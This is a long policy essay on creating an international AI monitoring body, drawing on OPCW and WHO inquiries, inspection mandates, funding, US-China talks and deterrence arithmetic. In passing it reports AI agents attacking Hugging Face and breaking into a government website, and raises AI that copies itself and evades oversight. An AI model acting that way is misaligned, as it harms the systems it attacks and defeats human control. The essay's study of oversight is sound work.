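On 7 April 2018, during a Syrian government offensive, a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed 43 people whom the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW (2023), later identified by name. An OPCW fact-finding team reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but the team had no mandate to decide who was responsible.

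Two months later an engineering assessment by an OPCW inspector appeared online. The inspector thought someone had probably placed the two gas cylinders by hand. The official account suggested they had fallen from the air, which pointed to the government's side, the only one with aircraft. The official report had not mentioned the assessment. Al-Bab (2019) quotes the group that published the assessment as claiming that France, Britain and the United States had "hijacked" the OPCW. A second inspector also challenged the report. In March 2021 the Courage Foundation's *Leading International Voices and Chemical Weapons Experts Call for Accountability and Transparency* (2021) publicised a protest letter whose signatories included José Bustani, the OPCW's first head.

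The OPCW hired outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people. OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that the first inspector was not on the fact-finding team, had not seen all its evidence, and had given confidential files to university professors against instructions. The second had left the OPCW before the final seven months, when the team did most of its analysis. The investigators did not find enough evidence that either man had sent the document to the website. Syria, the accused government, then sent the OPCW a list of questions about the inquiry that it wanted answered in public (Syrian Mission to the OPCW, *Note Verbal*, 2020).

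These findings were good reasons to trust the team over the two inspectors, but the inquiry investigated leaks and did not test the engineering. A better reply came in 2023, when a separate team finished a two-year investigation into who was responsible. OPCW (2023) concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. After Syria's government fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma told AFP that officials had pressured them to give investigators false testimony.

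The evidence therefore supports the OPCW's conclusion, but the OPCW could have avoided some of the damage by publishing the dissenting assessment in 2019 with a technical answer. Nobody could then have accused it of hiding the assessment. An AI inspectorate would have even more need of a rule that dissenting assessments be published with technical answers, because its staff would often disagree about what a test proved, and outsiders could not repeat the test without access to the model.

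### COVID-19: a joint inquiry with the host

In May 2020 the World Health Organization's member states asked its director general to look for the source of the virus that causes COVID-19. The organisation cannot enter a country without permission, so it negotiated terms with China. Under the terms, 17 international and 17 Chinese experts would write a joint report, and Chinese scientists would do much of the research before the international experts arrived. They reached Wuhan in January 2021 and spent two of their four weeks in quarantine.

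The joint report by the World Health Organization and China on the origins of Covid-19, published in March 2021, called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" and judged that the virus had probably passed from bats to people through another animal. Critics said that China had controlled the evidence. The international team had asked for raw data on 174 early patients and received summaries. One of its members, Peter Daszak, led an organisation that had funded coronavirus research at a Wuhan laboratory. The team's head, Peter Ben Embarek, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterpart had agreed to include the laboratory theory only if the report recommended no specific studies of it.

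Chinese officials replied that the law prevented the visitors from taking some patient data away, but that the visitors had been able to look at it. On the day the report came out, fourteen governments, including that of the United States, complained about missing data. Tedros agreed that the team had not examined the laboratory theory thoroughly enough. In July 2021 he proposed audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China refused. A new group of WHO advisers concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured an animal source, but that they could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the information they needed.

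Having equal numbers of Chinese and international experts helped get the international team into China and made the report acceptable there, but the Chinese half could not be independent of its government. If the WHO had insisted on independence, its experts might never have reached Wuhan. They could still have been stricter about method by listing the data they had not seen and declining to rate the laboratory theory. An AI body should have an explicit right to publish the finding "unable to verify" and to name whoever withheld the evidence.

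### What the body may examine

Governments settle much of this in the mandate, which sets out what a body may do. The UN Panel's mandate excludes military AI. Such a limit makes it easier for powerful states to agree, but a government can escape scrutiny by moving a project into its defence ministry.

Nuclear safeguards offer a compromise. A government can withdraw submarine fuel from inspection while the fuel is in military use, but it has to make arrangements with the IAEA and keep the agency informed of the total quantity. An AI agreement could similarly require armed forces to declare their chips and large training runs but let them keep their uses of AI secret. Generals would still dislike letting rivals learn how much compute they had.

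The mandate also has to set a threshold. Inspectors can apply a compute limit by arithmetic, which leaves little room for accusations of bias, but the limit becomes less useful as algorithms improve. A capability limit is more closely tied to the danger, but someone has to choose the tests and interpret the results, and a government whose project failed would blame the testers. It is better to use compute to decide which projects a government must declare, and capability tests to decide what happens to those projects next.

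Someone would then have to lower the compute figure regularly. If every change needed a new treaty, one government could block it. The ozone treaty avoids this by letting a two-thirds majority tighten existing limits for everyone, if that majority includes most rich and most poor countries.

### Whose permission counts

Britain's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that voluntary access is quick to arrange but easy to lose. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

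In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British until the US government had tested them, because it wanted to secure American systems first. A senior official gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic appeared to have complied. But the institute's director told Parliament the same month that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

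On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute could again test the latest models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him as warning that a country relying on "someone else's technology" must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Nobody had accused the UK institute of bias or bad work. It lost access and regained it because the White House changed its mind twice, and Britain is one of the closest US allies. A UN unit with Chinese engineers on its staff could expect less patience. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British strategy that relies on the UK institute for more than two years "unserious", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The October reversal does not refute that view, because Washington could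 change its mind again.

Compulsory access under a treaty would also depend on the host state's consent, but the state would give it once, in advance. If it later shut inspectors out, it would be breaking a promise to every other member, as North Korea did. Under a voluntary arrangement, a government could end access with a phone call to a company. However, fewer states would sign a treaty with compulsory access, and those with the most to hide would be the most likely to stay out.

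### Who hears first, and who keeps the secrets

The White House wants to test models first, which raises a problem that any international body would also face. Suppose testers find that a new model can exploit a flaw in software that hospitals use in 100 countries. If one government hears two weeks before the others, it can fix its own hospitals' software, and its intelligence service can use the flaw against other countries in the meantime. If all 193 UN members hear at once, some may exploit the flaw before others have fixed it.

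The body could tell the software's maker immediately, inform every government on the same day that a dangerous capability exists, and release the technical details after the repair. Findings about a government's conduct need a different rule. The accused government should have a few days to correct factual errors but no power to delay publication.

Companies will also want protection for their trade secrets. The OPCW sorts confidential information into three levels of sensitivity, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that still bind them after they leave. An AI body could copy these rules and use techniques that let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights. But strict secrecy rules also make it an offence for an inspector to reveal that managers have suppressed a finding. The agreements should therefore let staff take a complaint to an outside reviewer with clearance to read the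 evidence, so that they have an alternative to leaking it.

### The head, the money and the staff

If the Security Council has to approve the head of a monitoring body, every permanent member has a veto over the choice. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, first proposed Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's former chairman, to lead UNMOVIC. Russia and China objected to Ekéus, who had spent six years exposing Iraqi deception, so Annan turned to Hans Blix, who also proved independent.

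Putting decisions to a vote of all members prevents any one state from vetoing them, but powerful states can still influence the result. In April 2002, after an American campaign, the OPCW's members dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States accused him of mismanagement. Bustani believed he was dismissed for trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have led to inspections there while the United States was preparing for war. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the following year. The head of an AI body would be better protected from such pressure with a single long term that members could end early only for proven misconduct.

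Governments can also apply pressure less openly, through funding. UN members fund the regular budget through assessed contributions, which are compulsory and based mainly on national income. The United States owes 22% and China about 20%. If the regular budget funded an AI observatory costing $100 million a year, the two countries it would most need to judge would owe about $42 million of that.

Compulsory dues also arrive late or not at all. At the end of 2025, members owed the UN nearly $1.6 billion, a record, and the United States owed most of it. In January 2026 Guterres warned that the organisation could run out of cash by July. UN rules made the shortage worse by requiring the organisation to credit members for unspent money, even money they had never paid. A member loses its vote in the General Assembly only when its debt reaches two years' dues, and even then it keeps any seat on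 the Security Council.

Voluntary funding is faster but lets donors choose what they pay for, and the UN Panel has already faced accusations of conflicts of interest over its donors. UNMOVIC had a third source, 0.8% of the revenue from Iraqi oil sold under UN supervision. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a levy on chips. A charge of $10 a year on each of the world's 15 million H100 equivalents would raise $150 million a year. Oil importers already pay a similar charge into an international fund for tanker spills. American companies would still pay most of the chip levy, but a government that wanted to punish the observatory for a finding would have to change a law to stop the payments.

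The cheapest way to staff a monitoring body with experts is secondment, in which their own governments or companies keep paying them. Secondees bring recent knowledge, but their loyalties can be divided, as UNSCOM discovered. Career staff are easier to protect from pressure, but their knowledge of AI would soon be out of date. The 1999 panel on Iraq suggested a core of permanent staff with temporary specialists from a roster. For AI, the specialists could serve for two or three years on UN salaries and be barred from returning to a company they had inspected until some time after they left.

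### Depending on the companies

The body would have to recruit those specialists from an industry that pays far more than it could. Apart from senior leaders, staff at Britain's institute earn at most £145,000 a year, and The Star reports that many turned down packages worth millions. The institute has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, a budget few international bodies could match. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. An international AI body should also require its staff to sell any stakes in AI companies.

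Inspectors who sell their shares in AI companies may still feel loyal to former colleagues or hope to work with them again. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a newsletter essay hostile to any international body, predicts that AI company employees would end up running such a body and would write rules that kept out competitors. The prediction goes too far, since academics and government testers can also do the work. But the risk is real when the same body sets rules and tests models. Giving these jobs to separate organisations, and allowing industry specialists only in the one that tests models, would reduce the risk.

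Companies also have influence because they control the evidence. The British institute has no regulatory power, and a company that disliked a harsh report could withhold its next model. Developers do not tell the institute how they train their top models. It has found serious safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which suggests that its dependence on companies has not stopped it from reporting problems. But it keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot tell what it decided not to publish.

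The Royal Society's *The United Nations’ role in international AI governance*, a summary of a 2024 workshop, says the underlying problem is that AI developers, unlike companies in international aviation, can enter the market without sharing any information. The buyers' plans to make tests a condition of sale would change that, and would give inspectors a claim to access that did not depend on good relations with the companies.

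### A hidden system

Suppose an AI observatory's analysts conclude that a permanent member of the Security Council has secretly trained a model that can shut down foreign power grids. They have satellite images of an undeclared data centre, testimony from an engineer who worked there, and inconsistent chip records.

Under a weak mandate, the observatory covers only civilian AI and relies on voluntary access. Its head writes to the government, which replies that the site is military. The observatory's lawyers agree that the site is outside the mandate. The analysts can still mention the missing chips in their annual report, but the government sees the draft first and objects. The head, who wants a second term and a donation, settles for a sentence about incomplete data from "some states".

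An angry analyst then leaks the satellite images. The government points out that the analyst is on loan from a rival's defence ministry and dismisses the images as propaganda. The observatory cannot confirm or discuss the story, so most governments believe whichever side they already trusted. Power companies elsewhere do not know whether they are in danger.

Under a strong mandate, the agreement covers every large training run, whoever owns it, and requires a government to admit inspectors within 72 hours. The observatory asks to enter on Monday, and by Thursday the government has refused, which is itself a violation. On Friday every member receives the same report. It lists as confirmed that the data centre exists, that the chips are missing and that the government refused entry, and it lists the engineer's description of the model as unverified.

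Nine of the Security Council's 15 members can put the matter on its agenda, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. The accused government can still veto sanctions. If it did, a 2022 resolution would require the General Assembly to meet within ten working days to debate the veto. The Assembly could condemn the government but could not order any state to act.

Although the UN would not punish the offender, the strong mandate therefore gives other countries time to protect themselves. They could disconnect their grid controls from the internet, and chip-making countries could stop supplying the offender. But a rival might bomb the data centre, or use the report to justify building the same kind of model. The observatory could leave the location out of its report, though a rival with good satellites might find it anyway.

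A permanent member could foresee all this before signing, so it would accept the strong mandate only if it feared a rival's hidden AI system more than it valued being able to hide its own.

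## Why states disagree about oversight

The American and Chinese governments both say that people must keep control of AI, but neither has offered to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. They set out their positions at a high-level UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security on 23 September 2026. Many governments there wanted international institutions to help govern AI. The United States rejected the idea outright, while China supported it in general terms.

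### The United States: no global regulator

Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Council that rapid progress in AI was no reason "to constrain it with new global governance structures", dpa-AFX reported. He cited Trump's speech to the General Assembly and said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

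Kratsios has held this position for at least a year. He rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the Council in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He did so again in New Delhi in February 2026, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports, about a week after the United States voted against the UN Panel. In that speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he praised Vice President JD Vance for turning the discussion from safety to opportunity a year earlier.

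Kratsios would prefer each government to develop its own expertise and share good practice with others. At home, the White House relies on its voluntary September accord with AI companies. Foreign governments are not parties to the accord, so it gives them no right to see what the companies' auditors find.

American officials believe that their country leads in AI and that the lead is worth a great deal. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters in November, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. But after meeting Xi Jinping that month, Trump said both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided the rules did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. His objection to international oversight therefore seems to be mainly about who makes the rules. He will discuss them with Xi but will not accept a body in which other countries can outvote the United States.

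### China: the UN, and an organisation of its own

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, attacked the United States in his speech without naming it. According to dpa-AFX, he accused "certain major Powers" of pursuing "digital hegemony" and of forcing other countries to choose their technology over China's. He wanted more open-source AI and wanted technology companies to accept legal regulation and public oversight. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that he also called for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation.

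Fu also promoted China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023. It says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, proposes testing systems according to their risk, and supports talks within the UN on an international AI institution. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. It was still a proposal on 14 July 2026, when *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended keeping it separate from US-China talks. Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). Countries like these are the organisation's most likely members.

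Chinese officials still describe the UN as the main channel for governing AI. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, repeated this on 28 September when a reporter asked whether talks with the United States would be enough (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China risks little by supporting the UN, because it can veto any binding order to open a data centre.

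Each government is most hostile to oversight of what its own industry does best. American companies build the most capable models, so a limit on large training runs would hurt them most. Chinese developers publish the weights of almost all their models, which helps spread Chinese technology around the world, so a limit on releasing weights would hurt China most. MacCarthy and Schonander expect that Chinese officials would see American pressure for such a limit as an attempt to hold back China's industry.

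American chip controls deepen China's suspicion of oversight. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry said that American rules on chips and overseas computing were meant to suppress Chinese AI (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026)). American officials say openly that they want to stay ahead, so Chinese officials have some reason to wonder whether a safety inspection would serve the same purpose.

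### The models that disappeared in June

In June 2026 other countries learned how much their access to advanced AI depends on the US government. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards that blocked sensitive questions about biology and cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government issued an export control order restricting foreign access to both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic then withdrew Fable from the public altogether, presumably because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. By mid-July the government had lifted its controls on Fable, but only approved American users could use the more capable Mythos 5.

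If a Brazilian hospital group had started using Fable on 10 June to schedule operations, it would have lost the software two days later because of an order that the Brazilian government had no part in and could not appeal. Brazilian officials would also have had no independent way to judge whether the model was dangerous enough to justify the order. An international monitoring body could have given them that judgement, though it could not have cancelled the order.

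A government in this position can press for international rules, fund its own models, or switch to models with published weights. Switching is the cheapest option, and no foreign government could take the downloaded weights away. However, the best of these models are mostly Chinese. An international body would also find it much harder to monitor thousands of downloaded copies than a model on one company's servers. The suspension therefore gave other countries reason both to want oversight and to choose the models that are hardest to oversee.

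### Middle powers and poorer countries

The middle powers that spoke at the Council favoured rules. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, asked for an international framework to regulate AI, as have the leaders of Norway and Finland. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments could not leave it to technology companies to protect the public, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. These countries have less to lose from oversight than the United States or China, because they host few of the companies that inspectors would visit.

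Many developing countries are more concerned about getting access to AI. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their capacity in AI. The resolution was easy to agree on because it restricts nobody. More than 140 countries sponsored it, and the United States supported it.

Developing countries have good reasons for this order of priorities. They have very little AI computing power, and a health minister who cannot find enough doctors will care more about getting a tool that screens patients than about inspecting a laboratory in California. The unequal bargain behind nuclear inspections is also an unattractive precedent. Fu appealed to resentment of this inequality when he told the Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

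Poorer countries need protection from AI accidents and attacks, perhaps more than rich ones do, because they have fewer engineers to repair the damage. A monitoring body could win their support by offering computing time, training and early warnings along with its inspections. If it offered only inspections, they might reasonably see it as a way for the countries ahead in AI to keep their advantage.

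### What the companies asked for

The American executives at the UN meeting asked for more international oversight than their government would accept. Sam Altman said that companies should not build AI systems without strong evidence that people can monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for warning governments and the operators of critical infrastructure. These proposals are more modest than the inspectorate he and two colleagues suggested in 2023.

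Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Verification is the most demanding of these proposals because it would require access to companies in both the United States and China.

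Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested that developers should have to share complete records of what their agents do. Outside researchers had needed such records to correct OpenAI's account of the July attack on Hugging Face. Delangue also wanted wider use of open-source AI, which would benefit his company because it hosts open models.

Commercial motives probably influenced the others too. A large company can afford testing rules that would burden a small competitor, and Wagman thinks it is fair to ask whether the leaders of a race have competitive reasons for wanting to slow it, though she finds this suspicion harder to sustain since the Hugging Face attack. Amodei's support for cooperation has limits. He refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and no Chinese institution was among the 150 organisations that Anthropic allowed to use the model to repair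 their software.

### The case that monitoring is futile

Some opponents of an international body accept that AI is dangerous but think that monitoring cannot help. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A state gains an advantage if it secretly keeps building powerful AI while its rival holds back.
2. The rival cannot see that this is happening.
3. An agreement therefore slows down only the state that keeps its word.

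The Dossier, a newsletter, makes this argument against a plan by AI company employees to slow frontier development. It assumes that the United States would keep its word and China would not. Its example is the Paris climate agreement, under which the United States promised quick cuts in emissions and China promised to stop increasing its own by about 2030. But China stated that target openly, so the example shows that the United States accepted unequal terms, not that China cheated.

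Wagman accepts that a state gains by cheating and points out that this applies to both China and the United States. If Chinese officials restrained their developers while American laboratories carried on in secret, China would fall behind. Each government therefore needs confidence that the other is also holding back.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that cheating is invisible. Large data centres emit signals that a satellite could detect, although the Dossier says that AI emits none. The claim is closer to the truth for small data centres and for how a company uses a finished model. The conclusion follows only if the chance of detection is too low to discourage cheating, which depends on what the cheater stands to gain and lose.

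### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a state that cheats gains G if nobody detects it and loses L if somebody does. Count keeping the agreement as zero. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating brings an average return of

(1 − *p*) × G − *p* × L

The return is negative, and cheating is a bad bet, when

*p* > G ÷ (G + L)

If the gain is 4 and the loss is 1, inspectors need a better than 80% chance of detecting the violation. If the loss rises to 4, the threshold falls to 50%. The table applies this to the earlier example of random quarterly visits to 100 declared data centres, one of which is breaking the rules.

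| Situation | Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Chance of detection needed | Sites to visit each quarter to reach it within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating wins the race, and the penalty is trivial | 99 | 1 | 99% | 69 |
| Cheating brings a large gain, and the penalty is light | 4 | 1 | 80% | 34 |
| The penalty equals the gain | 4 | 4 | 50% | 16 |
| Cheating brings little, and the penalty is heavy | 1 | 4 | 20% | 6 |

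A heavier penalty can thus replace more than half of the inspections, but only if it is credible, as the North Korean case showed. If the United States or China broke an agreement, the main penalty would be that the other stopped complying, which would be a large loss only for a government that valued its rival's restraint.

Governments would also disagree about how much a state could gain by cheating. Trump's remark that the winner of the race "wins" would put the United States in the first row, where almost no inspectorate could deter cheating. An official who expected a rival to copy any new model within six months would estimate a much smaller gain.

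The formula also assumes that inspectors detect cheating in time to stop the state from benefiting. If they discover a secret training run only after the model is finished, the state keeps its gain and then incurs the penalty. If the gain and the penalty are both 4, a state that is certain to be caught would still end up no worse off than if it had complied. An AI inspectorate would therefore need to find violations within weeks, before the training run ends.

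### What inspectors would learn

Arms control monitoring has to show enough of a state's weapons to prove that it is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information against it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. They find the same trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War.

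An AI inspection could reveal efficient training methods that a rival could copy and the locations of chips that a rival could bomb. A state will therefore sign an oversight agreement only if it values mutual restraint more than the secrets it expects to lose.

For example, a government might value mutual restraint at 3. It would refuse inspections that had an 80% chance of detecting a violation but exposed secrets worth 5. It could accept less intrusive inspections that had a 50% chance and exposed secrets worth 2. But a 50% chance deters cheating only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from cheating. With a light penalty, only the more intrusive inspections would deter cheating, and the government would refuse those.

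Both governments have to pass this test, and the one in the lead will find it harder because it has more secrets to protect and may expect to win without an agreement. This is one explanation for why American officials are more hostile to international oversight than Chinese officials are. If China took the lead, the two governments might swap positions.

Engineers could build tools, such as the proposed neutral data centre, that reveal fewer secrets for the same chance of detection, but inspectors would still have to know where the chips are.

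### Agreement without trust

Wagman thinks the United States and China can make a pact without trusting each other or sharing any values. They would need to agree only on the catastrophes they both want to avoid, such as losing control of an AI system that can copy itself and evade oversight. She concedes that perfect verification is impossible, but aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that both governments prefer to comply.

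Her proposal is strongest where the warning signs are visible from outside. One sign she suggests watching for is unusual growth in a developer's use of chips, which inspectors could measure. Another is how much AI research AI does by itself, which inspectors could learn only from a company's internal records. An agreement that relied on the second sign would be much less likely to detect a violation.

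Fear of accidents could also make cheating less attractive. Suppose a secret project is worth 4 to a state if it goes well and −8 if it causes an accident, and the chance of an accident is one in four. The project is then worth 1 on average (0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8). If the state would lose 4 by being caught, inspectors would need a 20% chance of finding the project to deter the state, instead of the 50% needed without the accident risk.

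Fear of an AI accident gives a government reason to accept oversight only if it believes the accident could happen to its own project. Officials who trust their own engineers and think their rivals are careless may speed up to get there first. It is hard to tell from public statements which view a government holds. Xi said at the White House that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", and Trump has said that "we have to watch it", but neither committed to slowing anything down.

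A third approach is to begin with promises that neither side has much reason to break. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander think each leader would have followed that policy whatever the other did, and that the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it. Borrowing a term from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, they recommend similar "parallel" steps for AI. Experts from both governments would compare how they test models for cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable software, without bargaining over limits.

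Other American specialists want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants them to lead to constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks they could define red lines for matters such as cyberattacks and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both aims premature. They are probably right about what the governments will accept soon, but parallel steps avoid the verification problem by leaving out everything either side would want to cheat on, and would not slow a race.

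Governments may be tempted to cheat even on a narrow ban. Every government could plausibly support Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons, but some might secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had supported. The ban would still help against terrorists, whom governments have strong reasons to stop.

### The incident channel

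The talks the United States and China began in 2026 are the best available test of these arguments. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, their governments confirmed they would hold a dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first session in September, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

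*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to SI and the Chinese one to AI. According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House had said that the two leaders agreed to use Trump's term.

VietNamNet, drawing on a report by the Russian broadcaster RT, noted that neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

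These details would decide whether the channel worked. Suppose an American company's agent broke into a Chinese government website, as OpenAI's did in Australia. The company would have to notice and tell the US government. An official there would have to decide that the event was serious enough to report and know whom to call in Beijing. The Chinese official who answered would have to judge whether the break-in was an accident. If the two sides had already agreed on a definition and exchanged a few minor reports, that official would have some reason to believe the American account.

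Another weakness is the dialogue's link to trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry says the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gives the talks senior leaders who already meet regularly, but it also ties the talks to disputes over tariffs and chips. MacCarthy and Schonander had advised keeping export controls out of the talks and warned that both sides needed to send technical experts. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent specialists, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

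Trump did not seem eager to expand the talks. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is". Afterwards, he said that he and Xi had not spent much time on it and that the United States would not share its advances because it was so far ahead. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that analysts still valued the small steps, including a promised memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries.

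### The Shenzhen summit and after

Bessent described a more ambitious agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Writing in the Chinese publication Caixin two weeks later, Gilad Abiri also thought the talks should turn to what developers must do before they release a system. Testing would be a useful subject because governments can exchange methods without revealing the models they test.

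Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This went well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the summit. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems.

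The United States and China have not said what human involvement means in their agreement on military AI. It could mean that a commander approves each strike, or that a commander approves a whole operation and lets software choose hundreds of targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have tried to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. An army that removed human approval might gain speed without anyone outside noticing. The agreement will therefore hold only if both armies prefer to keep people in charge anyway.

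The rivalry continued around the summit. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent then said on television that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models. This was untrue, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. If American officials describe AI attacks as a Chinese problem, they will find it awkward to use a channel for admitting their own accidents.

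The United States and China scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, but by 5 December neither appeared to have published any result. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January (Sky News Arabia). They could use the meeting to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to name the offices that will send and receive alerts. Neither step would require inspectors or expose a company's secrets, so the usual objections to verification would not explain a failure to take them.

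## How a UN-based body could be created

The other 191 UN members would learn nothing from an incident channel between Washington and Beijing. If those countries want a monitoring body that reports to all of them, they have five legal ways to create one. In general, the routes that no great power can block give the body the least authority.

| Route | Who can block it | What powers it can give | Does it bind a state that stays out? |
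|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | No single state, since a two-thirds majority is always enough | Collecting and publishing evidence; visits only by consent | No |
| Treaty creating an agency linked to the UN | Nobody, unless the treaty names states that must join before it takes effect | Anything the members accept, including inspections | No |
| Security Council decision | Any of the five permanent members | Compulsory inspections and sanctions | Yes |
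| Larger mandate for an existing UN agency | Usually a large minority of its members | Whatever its founding treaty allows | No, and members can sometimes opt out too |
| Group of willing states that the UN later recognises | Nobody outside the group | Anything the members accept, plus pressure through trade | Not legally, though staying out may cost it business |

### What each route can deliver

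The General Assembly could set up an AI observatory by resolution, as it set up the UN Panel, and could pay for it from compulsory dues. It created the Panel by consensus, but it can also act over objections. In December 2016 it voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create a team that would collect evidence of war crimes in Syria. Russia argued that the Assembly was exceeding its powers. Syria refused to admit the investigators, so for eight years they gathered documents, videos and testimony from outside the country and passed evidence to prosecutors in Europe. An AI observatory could likewise collect satellite images, customs data and reports from victims without American or Chinese consent, but it could not enter a data centre or make a company hand over its logs.

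An agency with inspectors needs a treaty, because states have to agree in advance to let the inspectors in. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so it matters which states must join before it takes effect. The nuclear test ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them have kept it out of force for 30 years. The IAEA's founding treaty avoided this problem by requiring 18 ratifications, including any three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, so no single power could hold up the agency. An AI treaty could take effect after, say, 30 ratifications, including any three of the ten countries with the most computing power. The agency could then open without the United States and China, although it would have little to inspect until one of them joined.

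States can negotiate a treaty quickly without the great powers. In December 2016 the General Assembly decided to open talks on banning nuclear weapons, and states adopted a treaty the following July, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it. A treaty on cybercrime took five years from the Assembly's vote to negotiate it, in December 2019, to its adoption. The United States opposed that vote but took part in the talks. A government that opposes an AI treaty might also prefer to help write it, though an American president would still need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify it.

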